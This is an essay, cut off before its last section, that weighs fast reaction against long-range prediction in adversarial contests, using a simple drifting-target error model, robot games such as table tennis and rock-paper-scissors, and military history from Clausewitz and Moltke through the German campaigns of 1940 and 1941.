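# Fast Decisions Versus Foresight in Adversarial Competition

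## What is compared: fast reaction and long-range prediction

A side in a contest can try to win by reacting faster than its opponent or by predicting further ahead. Most sides do some of both. Soldiers have argued about the balance for at least two centuries, and business strategists and computer scientists have their own versions of the argument. AI changes the argument because software can watch and respond far faster than any ministry or general staff. How far can fast observation and adaptation replace accurate long-range plans? Would reacting at machine speed give an AI an edge over slow institutions even if its predictions were poor?

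Sony AI, Sony's research division, built a table tennis robot called Ace. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the robot's delay between seeing and acting as 20.2 milliseconds, against roughly 230 for an elite human player. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace, still found a way to beat it. When Takenaka served with complex spin, Ace returned the ball with complex spin. When Takenaka used a plain "knuckle" serve, Ace returned a plainer ball that Takenaka could attack on the third shot, the server's next stroke. Will Dunham of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Takenaka thought this was the key to winning. Takenaka could not react as fast as Ace but could predict how it would return that serve.

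Ace predicts the flight of a spinning ball very well, but it predicted little beyond the ball in play. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, separates skill (the immediate motion) from tactics (choices from point to point) and strategy (how play develops over a match). Most of the robot's trial-and-error training went into skill, and Stone told Sony AI that tactics and strategy still had room for improvement.

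*What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that Ace has since done better, beating seven of the eight professionals it played between February and April 2026. One of them was Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world. Against a human, Hirano predicts where the opponent will wait for the next serve and how they will react to a different one. This depends on reading people, and she could not play "that kind of mind game" against Ace because she had no idea what it was thinking.

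These matches can't settle whether speed beats prediction, although the results appear to favor speed. All eight professionals were facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to find what Takenaka found. One of them, Shiomi, came back three weeks later and did slightly worse. Sony AI had also given the robot stronger motors, a larger neural network and better serves, and had cut the time it took to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Ace also improved partly by looking further ahead. Professionals' shots left it less time to react, so the engineers added a training reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early into position to hit it. They also had Ace vary its shots among nine combinations of aim and spin to make it harder to predict.

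### The terms

A *decision cycle* is one round of observing, interpreting, deciding, acting and seeing the result. The best-known version is the OODA loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Latency* is the time from an observation until the action based on it takes effect. It is different from how often a side acts. Ace's cameras measure the ball's position 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds, but each reading takes about 20 milliseconds to affect the robot's movement, so the system is handling several readings at once. A headquarters has the same problem if it issues new orders every morning based on reports that are three days old.

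*Tempo* is the rate at which one side acts relative to its opponent. *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, by the Canadian officer Luft (2023), cites NATO's definition, "the rate of military action relative to the enemy". Since tempo is relative, a side that doubles its pace gains no tempo if the enemy does the same. Luft complains that officers who chase speed forget timing. A boxer is most open in the gap between a jab and the cross that follows, so a punch that arrives in that gap can do more than one that is merely quick. Luft adds that if the information is wrong or misread, processing it faster may only lead to a bad decision sooner.

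*Foresight* is the ability to predict consequences, including the opponent's replies, well enough to choose better now. A forecast that wouldn't change the choice isn't worth waiting for. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead forecasts remain better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. Ace's horizon for the ball is a fraction of a second, while Takenaka's reached to the third shot. *Adaptation* is changing behaviour in response to results, which doesn't require prediction. For example, a player can try several serves and keep whichever wins points.

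An *irreversible move* is a choice whose harmful effects later adaptation cannot undo. Whether a move is irreversible depends on the level at which the contest is viewed. Military writers distinguish three levels: the *tactical* level is about winning a fight, the *operational* level about linking fights into a campaign, and the *strategic* level about using campaigns to reach a political aim. NATO's doctrine for joint operations, *AJP-3*, defines the operational level by that link and treats tactical successes mainly as means to strategic objectives. Speed can help at one level and do serious harm at another. In the autumn of 1950 the American general Douglas MacArthur hurried two large formations into North Korea. In Luft's account, the haste drew China into the war and led to several defeats that November and December. MacArthur's forces could adapt to the Chinese army once they faced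 it, but they could not undo China's entry into the war.

### A drifting target

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two actors try to hit a target that drifts by *m* a day in a constant direction and also wanders at random, with a variance that grows by *s*² a day.

The reactive actor knows nothing about the drift and aims at the last position it saw. If its latency is *L* days, then by the time the shot lands the target has drifted by *mL* and wandered with variance *s*²*L*. The mean squared error is therefore

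*m*²*L*² + *s*²*L*.

The forecaster knows the drift and aims ahead by the right amount. Only the wandering is left to cause a miss, so with a latency of *M* days the forecaster's error is

*s*²*M*.

If *m* and *s* are both 1, a reactive actor with a latency of one day has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The forecaster wins with any latency under two days, so knowing the drift makes up for almost a full extra day of delay. If the reactive actor's latency is instead a tenth of a day, its error falls to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. A forecaster who takes two days has an error of 2, about eighteen times as large.

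| Reactive latency (days) | Reactive error | Share of error due to drift | Forecaster wins with a latency under (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 110 | 91% | 110 |

The drift term shrinks with the square of latency, while the random term shrinks only in proportion to it. So as the reactive actor gets faster, its ignorance of the drift soon adds little to its error. If its latency is *L* days, the forecaster can be (*m*²/*s*²)*L*² days slower and still break even. For a latency of a tenth of a day, that is a hundredth of a day, or about fourteen minutes. The two terms are equal at a latency of *s*²/*m*², which is one day with these numbers. Below that, most of the reactive actor's error is noise that no forecaster could have removed at the same latency.

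The model also favors the forecaster by assuming it always knows the drift correctly. If its estimate is off by *e*, the error becomes *e*²*M*² + *s*²*M*. The reactive actor is equivalent to a forecaster who always predicts no drift, so its estimate is off by *m*. A forecaster who trusts a wrong long-range prediction can do worse than an actor with no forecast. If the target reverses direction and the forecaster doesn't notice, its error at a latency of one day is 4 + 1 = 5, against 2 for the reactive actor.

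The reactive actor could also watch the target for *T* days, estimate the drift from how far the target moved, and aim ahead accordingly. Its error would be *s*²*L* + *s*²*L*²/*T*. With a one-day latency and ten days of watching, that comes to 1.1, nearly as good as knowing the drift from the start. But this requires the drift to stay constant long enough to learn. Formal work on adaptive play, which dates from 1956, covers what a player can guarantee when the drift changes too quickly for that.

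Simulations of real pursuit problems show the same two forces. *Reflex* (2026) tested how well a simulated humanoid robot caught thrown objects when its visual input was delayed. It caught 88.4% with no added delay, 72.7% with 60 milliseconds and 32.3% with 120. A version trained without varying delays did worse throughout. When the controller used privileged simulator data instead of images, it caught 91.9% with a delay of 60 milliseconds but only 82.7% with none. It seems to have learned to compensate for the delays in its training, which amounts to predicting a short way ahead. Each figure comes from a single training run, and reruns differed by up to six points, so the sharp drop at long delays is much firmer evidence than the nine-point advantage at 60 milliseconds. *Group chasing tactics* (2017) simulated groups chasing a faster quarry and also found that predicting the quarry's path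 could suppress the harm done by delay.

### What the model leaves out

In the drifting-target model, a miss has no further consequences and the actor can aim again immediately. This suits table tennis rallies but not invasions or other irreversible moves, where the first error may determine how many more attempts the actor gets. A tenfold cut in latency is much less useful when there is only one attempt.

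Aiming also uses no resources in the model, whereas armies run out of fuel and firms run out of cash. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies a pursuer that has the information it needs to work out the target's whole path. The pursuer is penalized for effort, for any gap at the end and, in some versions, for distance from the target along the way. When effort is the only penalty during the pursuit, the best course is a straight line at constant speed towards the target's predicted final position, stopping a little short. When distance along the way is heavily penalized, the best course stays close to the target throughout and looks like chasing. Changing the penalties can therefore turn interception into chasing, with no change in latency or knowledge. A side seen chasing may have good foresight but lose too much by being out of position.

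The largest omission is that the target doesn't know anyone is aiming at it. A real opponent can feed the fast side false observations, or learn its habits and plan around them as Takenaka did. Something similar happened to AlphaStar, a program that the AI company DeepMind built for the strategy video game *StarCraft II*. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recounts that AlphaStar won ten straight games against two professionals in December 2018. One of them, MaNa, lost five of those games but won a live match the following month by exploiting a blatant failure in how AlphaStar managed its units. The live version had tighter limits on how it saw the map, so MaNa was facing a somewhat different opponent.

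The model suggests how much drift a target needs to exploit a reactive actor that always fires at an old position. If the actor's latency is one day, a drift of 1 is enough to produce an error of 2. If the latency is a tenth of a day, the target needs a drift of nearly 14 to produce the same error. Lower latency therefore makes the weakness harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. This calculation covers only an opponent who dodges. Takenaka didn't need to move any faster to exploit Ace's habit, and Ace could not have corrected the habit by reacting a few milliseconds sooner.

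### Two meanings of "substitute"

The claim that fast reaction can substitute for foresight is ambiguous. It may mean that a fast enough adapter does as well as a good forecaster in every contest, or that it does so only under certain conditions, which it should be possible to specify.

Fast reaction does not beat long-range prediction in every contest, since a fast reactor can make an irreversible mistake that a forecaster would have avoided. But some contests can be won without foresight. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors. A camera system reads the human hand every 2 milliseconds. A person needs about 60 milliseconds to form the shape. The robot starts moving about 30 milliseconds in and completes the winning shape within another 30, too quickly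 for the person to see the delay. "This has nothing to do with prediction," Ishikawa said of the robot in ABC News Radio's *Japanese Robot Never Loses Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2012). Skill at guessing an opponent's move does not help a person against it. However, this game favors reaction about as much as a game could, because the human commits first, in plain view, to one of three moves, each of which has a known winning answer, and nothing carries over to the next round.

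The conditional claim is therefore the one worth testing. Judging from the model and the games, the outcome probably depends on how short the fast side's latency is compared with the time over which drift overtakes noise, whether that side can survive and undo its mistakes, and whether its opponent has had time to learn its habits. For an AI facing a slow institution, a large latency advantage would settle only part of this. Historical cases are also harder to assess than a model. Nobody measured *m* and *s* for the French army in May 1940, so a historian who wants to know whether speed or foresight beat it has to infer this from what each side saw, when it saw it, and what it could still change.

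## Clausewitz to 1914: friction, uncertainty and mission command

In the drifting-target model, an actor always sees the target's last position correctly and can fire at any time. Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* that armies can count on neither. Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, died in 1831, and his widow published the book in 1832.

Clausewitz used the word *friction* for the many small difficulties in acting that make real war differ from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His example is a traveler with two stages of road left at the end of the day, an easy trip with post-horses on a good highway. Then the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, night falls, and the traveler is glad to reach any miserable lodging. An army meets such trouble in all its parts at once, because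 each battalion consists of individuals and the least important of them can hold it up. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

Friction does the most damage to plans that need many things to go right together. Suppose an attack needs twenty units to arrive on time, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. All twenty will arrive on time in only about 36% of cases. Clausewitz thought a commander with an iron will could overcome friction, but that doing so would also wear down the army.

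### Acting on bad reports

Clausewitz considered much of what commanders hear about the enemy contradictory, more of it false and most of it doubtful. Frightened people exaggerate, and listeners believe bad news more readily than good. An inexperienced officer is worst off when the reports agree, because each seems to confirm the last until he rushes into a decision that soon looks foolish.

Unreliable reports change the value of speed in the drifting-target model. If *m* and *s* stay at 1 and each report misplaces the target with a mean squared error of 4, an actor with a latency of a tenth of a day who fires on a single report has a total error of 0.11 + 4 = 4.11. Waiting another day raises the error from the target's movement to 1.21 + 1.1 = 2.31, but brings three more reports of the same sighting. If the four reports err independently, averaging them cuts the reporting error to 1 and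 the total falls to 3.31. The total instead rises to 6.31 if all four repeat one rumor, because averaging then leaves the reporting error at 4. Whether to wait therefore depends on where the reports came from, which a faster actor is no better at knowing.

In these conditions Clausewitz wanted a commander to have *coup d'oeil*, the ability to see quickly a truth that most people would miss or find only after long study, and resolution, the courage to act on it. Both qualities favor quick decisions, but Clausewitz did not want commanders to revise their decisions constantly. News arrives bit by bit, so learning more can leave a commander less certain. His rule for doubtful cases was to keep to the first opinion until a clear conviction forces a change. This keeps an army from marching back and forth in response to rumors, but it also means adapting late when the first opinion was wrong. Clausewitz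 admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell such firmness from obstinacy.

Although people often sum up these ideas as "the fog of war", Clausewitz never used the phrase, as *The fog-horn of war*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, points out. The closest he came was to write that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a fog (*Nebel*) of greater or lesser uncertainty. The phrase also leaves out friction, the other half of his argument, since a general who knew everything would still have to move guns along a muddy road.

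### What Moltke planned and what he left open

Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. In an 1871 essay, he argued that a general can rely on a plan only until the "first contact with the main hostile force" (as translated on WIST, a quotations website), because a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it. He was describing how far ahead a general can predict, and up to that point he planned hour by hour. The popular version, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", makes his argument sound like a dismissal of planning.

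Moltke's *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, written in 1887 and 1888, describes the German preparations. The staff had worked out where and when each body of troops would board its train, how long the journey would take, where it would stop for refreshments and where it would get off. Quarters and supply depots were ready at the other end. The king ordered mobilization on the night of July 16. When he reached Mainz fourteen days later, 300,000 men were on the Rhine or beyond it, an average of more than 21,000 a day. But the plan was limited by the capacity of the railways, and another 100,000 men had to wait three weeks for transport.

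Moltke's plan set general aims for the campaign beyond the frontier and left the rest to decisions on the spot. The Germans would head for Paris, push the French armies north, away from the fertile southern provinces, and attack with superior numbers wherever they found the enemy.

Prussia had the larger army, so the French planned to win by speed, crossing the Rhine near Strasbourg before the South Germans could join the Prussians. The plan required most of the French army to be in Alsace, but the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg, and 150,000 more had to get off at Metz. Regiments hurried to the frontier without their reservists or equipment. The reservists then jammed the stations, often because their depots did not know where the regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. The hope in Paris was that people would muddle through ("on se débrouillera").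 When Napoleon III arrived at Metz eight days after the declaration of war and ordered an advance, his marshals told him that the army was in no state to make one.

The French called up their reserves on July 15, a day before the Prussian order, but they fell behind because their decisions took so long to have any effect. In the drifting-target model, latency is fixed and foresight only improves the aim. But foresight can also shorten latency, so it need not compete with speed. In 1870, after years of Prussian work on timetables, the king's signature was enough to set an army moving.

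Moltke's staff could not eliminate friction by planning, though. On July 30 the German Third Army received a telegram ordering it to advance as early as possible. The telegraph had shortened the time an order took to arrive, but the army's headquarters still preferred to wait for another corps and its supply columns, and the Second Army set off without it.

Moltke is an interested witness. His nephew conceded in the preface that Moltke had arranged the results to agree with his plan of campaign, and Moltke remarked that published military history is always "dressed for effect". This is more reason to doubt his claims about what he intended all along than to doubt the train tables or the confusion at Metz.

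### Mission command step by step

Once the fighting began, an order from headquarters might arrive after the situation had changed. The Prussians responded with *Auftragstaktik*, in which commanders gave subordinates the aim and the reasons and left the method to them. This approach entered the German regulations in 1888. The US Army derives its *mission command* from it, and the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena.

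The manual's clearest example is a letter that the Union commander Ulysses S. Grant wrote to General William T. Sherman on April 4, 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant first stated his intent, which was for Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, then get as far as he could into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources. The common plan required all the Union armies to work together, so Sherman could not go after some other objective. Within those limits Grant left him "free to execute it in your own way", though a German commander would also have specified the resources and a time frame. Grant required a report and asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it six days later, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could therefore check that Sherman had understood him before the campaign began.

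A German order could be much shorter. *Commander's Intent*, on the website Tactical Notebook, gives the example "The advance guard will delay the enemy." The leader of the advance guard may choose any means, but he understands that he must keep the enemy busy and hold their full attention without launching a full-scale attack. The order can be this short because the officers giving and receiving it have studied the same infantry regulations.

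In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organization with less information than its task requires has only two ways to avoid doing the job worse. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. His passage opens *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, which identifies mission command with needing less information. "Detailed" command is the attempt to know more, with reports going up to one decision-maker and orders coming back down.

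Each headquarters that relays a report adds delay and some distortion. Suppose a battalion's report passes through three headquarters, each of which takes an hour to relay it, and the order returns by the same route at the same speed. Relaying the messages takes six hours, in addition to the time needed to make the decision. A battalion commander with the authority to act on what he sees avoids those six hours of delay.

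Better equipment can shorten the route information takes, but commanders tend to use it to ask for more information. According to the bookseller Powell's summary of his book, Van Creveld found that the telegraph, the radio and the helicopter all brought new limitations as well as new possibilities. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, adds that efforts to give senior American commanders a fuller picture have created enormous demand for information, which junior commanders must spend their time meeting.

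### What decentralized speed depends on

Mission command requires less foresight on the day of battle but a great deal in the years before it. Officers can act without waiting for orders only if they can guess what their commander would want and what neighboring units will do, and they learn this through common training. The army has to choose that training in advance, based on what it expects the next war to be like, so fast decisions in battle depend on a forecast made years earlier. If that forecast was wrong, units throughout the army may adapt quickly and still all do the wrong thing.

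An army also cannot get this ability by issuing a manual. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend, head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead.

Shared understanding also weakens over time. A commander's intent rests on a picture of how the fighting will go, and Lythgoe argues that this picture is no more likely to be accurate than the one behind a detailed plan. As events depart from it, officers loyally following the same intent begin to act in conflicting ways. Lythgoe's remedy is a continuous cycle of coordinating, spreading the plan, letting subordinates act and collecting their reports, which form the basis of the next version of the plan. Lythgoe also points out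 that Moltke thought it a serious matter to abandon a well-devised plan without pressing need, and that German staffs had planned and rehearsed the river crossing at Sedan in 1940.

Lythgoe's main evidence comes from Israel, which adopted German methods in the 1950s and decentralized even further than the Germans had. In the Sinai in 1956, its brigades fought almost independently, with mixed results. They failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. The army then gave divisions and corps more control, and in 1967 it won decisively. This is about as close as the history of command comes to an experiment, but in 1967 the Israeli air force also destroyed most of Egypt's on the first morning, and nobody can say how the looser system would have done with that advantage.

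A comparison within the 1967 war avoids some of this difficulty. Israel Tal's division improvised its advance along the coast after faulty intelligence upset its plan, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position at Umm-Qatef. Both succeeded. The US Army manual similarly recommends closer control for river crossings and air assaults and looser control for pursuits. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre uses what it calls contingency theory to argue more generally that the more uncertain the environment, the more an organization should decentralize. All of this rests on history and doctrine, and none of these works tested how the quality of a plan changes when the same staff gets more or less time to make it.

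The US Army's manual counts trust and training among the factors that should decide how much freedom a subordinate gets. Lythgoe objects that this lets an army's internal worries decide something that should depend on the enemy and the task. Lythgoe is right that the need for freedom comes from the enemy and the task, but the objection seems too hard on the manual. Even when the situation demands freedom, a commander gains little by granting it to officers who can't yet use it well.

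### The plan of 1914

In the usual account, Germany went to war in 1914 with a plan that reached far beyond the first battle. Alfred von Schlieffen, the outgoing chief of the general staff, had outlined a war against France in a memorandum dated December 1905, in which a strong right wing would sweep through Belgium and around the French armies. His successor was Moltke's nephew, who had written the preface to his uncle's history. The German History in Documents introduction to *The Schlieffen Plan* (1905) notes that the younger Moltke weakened the right wing to send more troops east. The advance ended in a retreat, and then in trenches from the North Sea to the Swiss frontier.

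Historians disagree about what failed. Schlieffen's admirers blamed his successor's changes. Gerhard Ritter, who published the memorandum in 1956, thought it had been a reckless gamble from the start. Since 1999 Terence Zuber has argued that it was never a war plan, because it used divisions that Germany did not have, and that it was instead a case for a larger army. Terence Holmes and others reply that it set out a real operational idea, which still shaped the campaign of 1914. If Zuber is right, 1914 is poor evidence about long-range plans, because Germany was not following a plan of Schlieffen's.

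In August 1914, a deployment plan built on railway timetables largely determined which countries Germany would fight. On August 1, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. By his own later account, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The kind of preparation that had let the Prussian army deploy so quickly in 1870 now let the German army deploy quickly in only one direction. Germany invaded Belgium three days later, and Britain entered the war that night. *War Without Policy* argues that the German army of 1866 to 1914 had rejected Clausewitz's principle that policy should direct war.

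## 1940 and 1941: two German campaigns compared

In May 1940 Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. In June 1941 much the same army, under many of the same generals, attacked the Soviet Union. In both campaigns armored divisions broke through the front and drove deep into the rear to cut off the defenders, while most of the infantry followed on foot. The Germans also relied both times on the mission command they had inherited from Moltke's army. By December 1941 the attack on the Soviet Union had failed outside Moscow.

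Because the German forces changed so little between the two campaigns, comparing them is a fair way to examine what German speed could achieve against different opponents. The comparison is much less useful for identifying which difference between the opponents mattered, because France and the Soviet Union differed in nearly everything. Distance alone could explain much of the difference in outcome. In 1940 the Germans broke through at Sedan and reached the Channel coast at Abbeville, about 230 kilometers away, while their objectives in 1941 lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometers from the start line.

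### A forecast of slowness

The Allies expected a long war and a German attack through central Belgium. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) describes how Maurice Gamelin, the French general who commanded the Allied armies, planned to send his best-equipped and most mobile forces there. In November 1939 he moved their planned defensive line 65 to 95 kilometers further east. He also committed the Seventh Army, much of which he had meant to keep in reserve near Reims, and in March 1940 he extended its planned advance to Breda in the Netherlands.

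This left the center of the front, behind the wooded hills of the Ardennes, thinly held. General Huntziger's army covered Sedan. On May 7, three days before the attack, he said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*.

The first German plans also put the main effort in the north. General Erich von Manstein wanted to attack through the Ardennes instead. Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, had him transferred to a corps in Stettin, but Manstein still met Hitler on February 17, 1940, as The History Reader's *Manstein and Sichelschnitt* recounts. HistoryNet attributes much of the change of plan to the crash of a German plane near Mechelen, Belgium, on January 10, which gave the Allies papers about the coming attack. But Halder's staff had tried out an Ardennes thrust before the crash.

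The Germans tested the thrust through the Ardennes in a war game that ran for several days between Christmas and New Year in 1939. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) reports that Colonel Ulrich Liss, head of the intelligence department that studied the western armies, commanded the Allied side and had to decide as an Allied commander would. The thrust worked very well against him. The historian Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* that such games let the Germans predict that the Allies would rush into Belgium and respond slowly to the real attack. General Heinz Guderian, who would lead the crossing at Sedan, ran his own game a few weeks beforehand. The historian Robert Citino told the broadcaster Rees that Guderian concluded from it that the French probably could not react very quickly.

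The Germans were therefore forecasting how long the French would take to react. A long column of vehicles on forest roads is in much greater danger if the enemy understands its purpose on the first day than on the fourth. The Germans were fast enough only if the French were slow, and Liss had studied the French army closely enough to judge whether they would be. May nevertheless concluded that policymakers should discount the advice of area experts. StrategyPage's *Book Review* objects that Liss predicted the Allied reaction correctly because he was an area expert.

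Other games dealt with German latency. The staff used maps and aerial photographs to work out how long armored columns would take to get through the Ardennes and where each would be at any time, much as Moltke's staff had done with trains. Not everyone believed the results. By Guderian's account, he proposed in February to attack across the Meuse on the fifth day, but Halder did not expect a proper attack before the ninth or tenth.

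### From the Meuse to the Channel

The Germans attacked on May 10 and reached the Meuse on May 12. Some of General Erwin Rommel's men crossed at Houx, north of Sedan, before midnight. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, the French corps commander, General Martin, did not hear of the crossing until seven the next morning, and General Corap, who commanded the army above him, did not know how serious the situation was until that evening.

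Guderian attacked at Sedan at 4 p.m. on May 13. He had received the order only the day before, but he had already written orders for a planning game at Koblenz, and according to Vego he reissued them with a new date and time. He had also rehearsed long, continuous air attacks with the commander of the supporting bombers. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, preferred a single mass raid and arranged one with a more senior air commander. The order for that raid reached the squadrons too late, so they flew the plan they had practiced, and the delay helped the Germans.

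French officers had trained for what they called methodical battle, in which senior commanders kept tight control, artillery prepared each stage of an attack, and units advanced from one line to the next when told to. Robert Doughty, an American officer and historian, is the best-known writer on this doctrine. The French hoped it would spare lives in a country short of men, but it also meant that a local commander usually waited for senior commanders to make arrangements. Those commanders were far away, with Huntziger's command post about 45 kilometers behind the front.

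On the evening of May 13, French gunners behind Sedan panicked at reports of German tanks, although none had yet crossed the river. The French ordered a counterattack by infantry and tanks that evening, but it did not begin until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing a new bridge. Later on May 14, a French armored division arrived south of Sedan to strike the bridgehead, but its corps commander spread it out along a defensive line. Many of these orders would have suited the situation several hours earlier.

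After breaking through, the Germans met little organized resistance. On May 16 and 17, Rommel took 10,000 prisoners while losing one officer and forty men, according to The New York Review of Books. German tanks reached the coast on May 20, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

The German high command did not fully trust its own forecast. It worried about a French counterattack from the south, a reasonable fear for anyone who assumed that the French could react as fast as the Germans. On May 17 Kleist ordered Guderian to stop. Guderian offered his resignation, then got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and kept going. On May 24 Hitler confirmed an order for the armor to halt short of Dunkirk. Historians still argue about why; explanations include worn-out tanks, marshy ground and a quarrel over who commanded the army. When the tanks moved again on May 27, the British had begun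 an evacuation that rescued about 338,000 Allied soldiers.

### The Blitzkrieg debate

For decades the usual explanation of Germany's victory in 1940 was *Blitzkrieg*, "lightning war", a supposed German doctrine of winning short wars with tanks and aircraft. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, disputes this in *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (first published in 1995, fifth edition 2022). He argues that German leaders had expected a war lasting years, like the First World War, and had planned their economy for it. HistoryNet's review of the English translation adds that nearly all German tanks were inferior to Allied ones. Frieser credits the victory to better doctrine for leading troops, along with a good deal of chance. In his view, the Germans fought a Blitzkrieg in 1940 without planning to, then deliberately planned one in 1941, which failed.

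A difference in numbers doesn't explain the result either. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, puts both sides at roughly 2,400 tanks and blames the French for failing to mass theirs. Speed is an obvious candidate, and John Boyd later made 1940 a leading example of his theory. But the French also predicted very badly, and Shuster argues that Gamelin's plan had set his armies up to fail before the fighting began.

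The battle of Gembloux, in central Belgium, gives some idea of how well methodical battle worked when the prediction was right. On May 14 and 15, German armor attacked French troops there, roughly where Gamelin had expected it. The French held, then withdrew because the front had collapsed further south. Intersec (2024) cites the historian Jeffery Gunsburg, who considers Gembloux a legitimate test of the French army's tactical ability, and it sides with those who blame French strategy rather than outdated tactics. But some of the best troops in the French army fought at Gembloux, while Sedan had reservists and unfinished defenses, so the two battles differed in more than whether the prediction was right.

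French slowness and bad prediction should probably be treated as connected, because the bad forecast lengthened French latency by putting the reserves far from where they were needed. Gamelin had sent his main reserve to the Netherlands on the basis of that forecast. Even if he had understood on May 13 what was happening at Sedan, and decided at once, those divisions would have needed days to come back. Preparation had also affected latency in 1870, when good preparation shortened it for the Prussians.

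The Germans were lucky as well. Georg-Hans Reinhardt, one of Kleist's two leading corps commanders, had already called the planned movement irresponsible when he learned, four days before the attack, that he would have only two roads through the Ardennes. The columns did jam, but Allied bombers largely left them alone. The Germans had rehearsed the plan too carefully for their victory to be "almost accidental", as the historian Geoffrey Wawro calls it in an interview in Rees's *Success of the German Army*. Still, a few alert reconnaissance pilots and a willing bomber command might have given the French the extra days they needed.

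### What the planners of 1941 got right and wrong

The German generals planned the invasion of the Soviet Union with their recent victory over France in mind. According to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, they expected to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dnieper and Dvina rivers, before those armies could retreat into the interior. They believed that the Soviet Union had no large reserves to replace these armies and that its government would then collapse. They expected the whole campaign to take eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week break to resupply. Megargee attributes much of this confidence to racism and to what he calls "victory disease".

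The planners tested the 1941 campaign in a series of war games, as they had the 1940 campaign. In December 1940 they concluded that German forces would be insufficient unless they broke Soviet resistance before reaching a line from Lake Peipus through Minsk to Kyiv. They also expected that the forces would have to stop for three weeks after the first battles and resume on the fortieth day. At another game that month, the army's supply staff studied how to get food and fuel to a force of three million men and 600,000 horses up to 800 kilometers forward. Halder and his deputy saw a need for winter clothing, but Hitler dismissed the matter because he expected the campaign to be over before winter.

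Vego and Megargee report enough of these forecasts to compare with what happened:

| | German forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the Dnieper and Dvina | Day 20 | About day 18, in the center |
| Soviet divisions destroyed | 240 | 248 |
| Soviet divisions left to fight | 60 | 220 |
| Size of the Red Army at the start | 2 million | Over 5 million |
| Length of the campaign | 11–14 weeks | Undecided after 24 weeks |

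The Germans predicted their own performance very accurately. They reached the rivers on time and destroyed almost exactly as many divisions as they had expected. But they were wrong by a factor of nearly four about how many divisions would remain, an error they could not fix by moving faster.

The war games for the two campaigns seem to differ in what the players had to predict. Liss had to guess how an army the Germans knew well would behave over a week or two. In the December games Eberhard Kinzel, his counterpart for the east, had to represent a state whose reserves the Germans had hardly been able to observe. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes a German intelligence summary that qualifies its description of the top of the Soviet command with "probably" and adds that details are unknown. A war game can't correct a wrong count of the enemy's reserves if the umpires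 use the same count.

### Halder's diary

The invasion began on June 22, 1941. By July 1 the Germans had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone. Two days later Halder wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to call the campaign won "inside of fourteen days". He expected only partial forces beyond the Dvina and Dnieper rivers. But by July 1 the Soviet Union had called up 5.3 million more men. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviets sent 13 new field armies into the fighting in July and 14 in August. Over the year they moved 97 existing divisions west and created at least 194 new ones. Together these outnumbered the divisions the Germans destroyed, although the counts cover somewhat different periods and many of the new divisions were weak.

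Halder's entry for August 11 is very different. He wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360. When they smashed a dozen, "the Russians simply put up another dozen." Megargee warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, and the figure of 200 doesn't match the roughly 300 implied by the war game Halder had directed in February. But Halder is unlikely to have invented the July 3 entry, since it hurts his reputation. The August count was also not far off. The American historian David Glantz puts Soviet strength on August 1 at 401 divisions, after the loss of 46.

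Halder took more than five weeks to see that the central assumption of the campaign was wrong. In that time German armored commanders had gone through dozens of decision cycles, most of them successfully. They could see the enemy in front of them, but they could not have known from what they saw on a given day how many divisions were forming beyond the Volga. Even after August 11, Halder did not revise the aim and still believed that one more blow would finish the Red Army.

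Meanwhile the advance had slowed around Smolensk, more than 350 kilometers from Moscow. Army Group Center had to stop for about two weeks to deal with three encircled Soviet armies, while other Soviet forces attacked its flanks. Glantz's *Barbarossa Derailed* estimates that it had advanced about 20 kilometers a day until then, pauses included, a rate that would have brought it to Moscow in another two or three weeks. A quarter or more of its transport vehicles had also broken down in the first month, and the infantry could not keep up with the tanks.

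### Kyiv, the mud and the failure before Moscow

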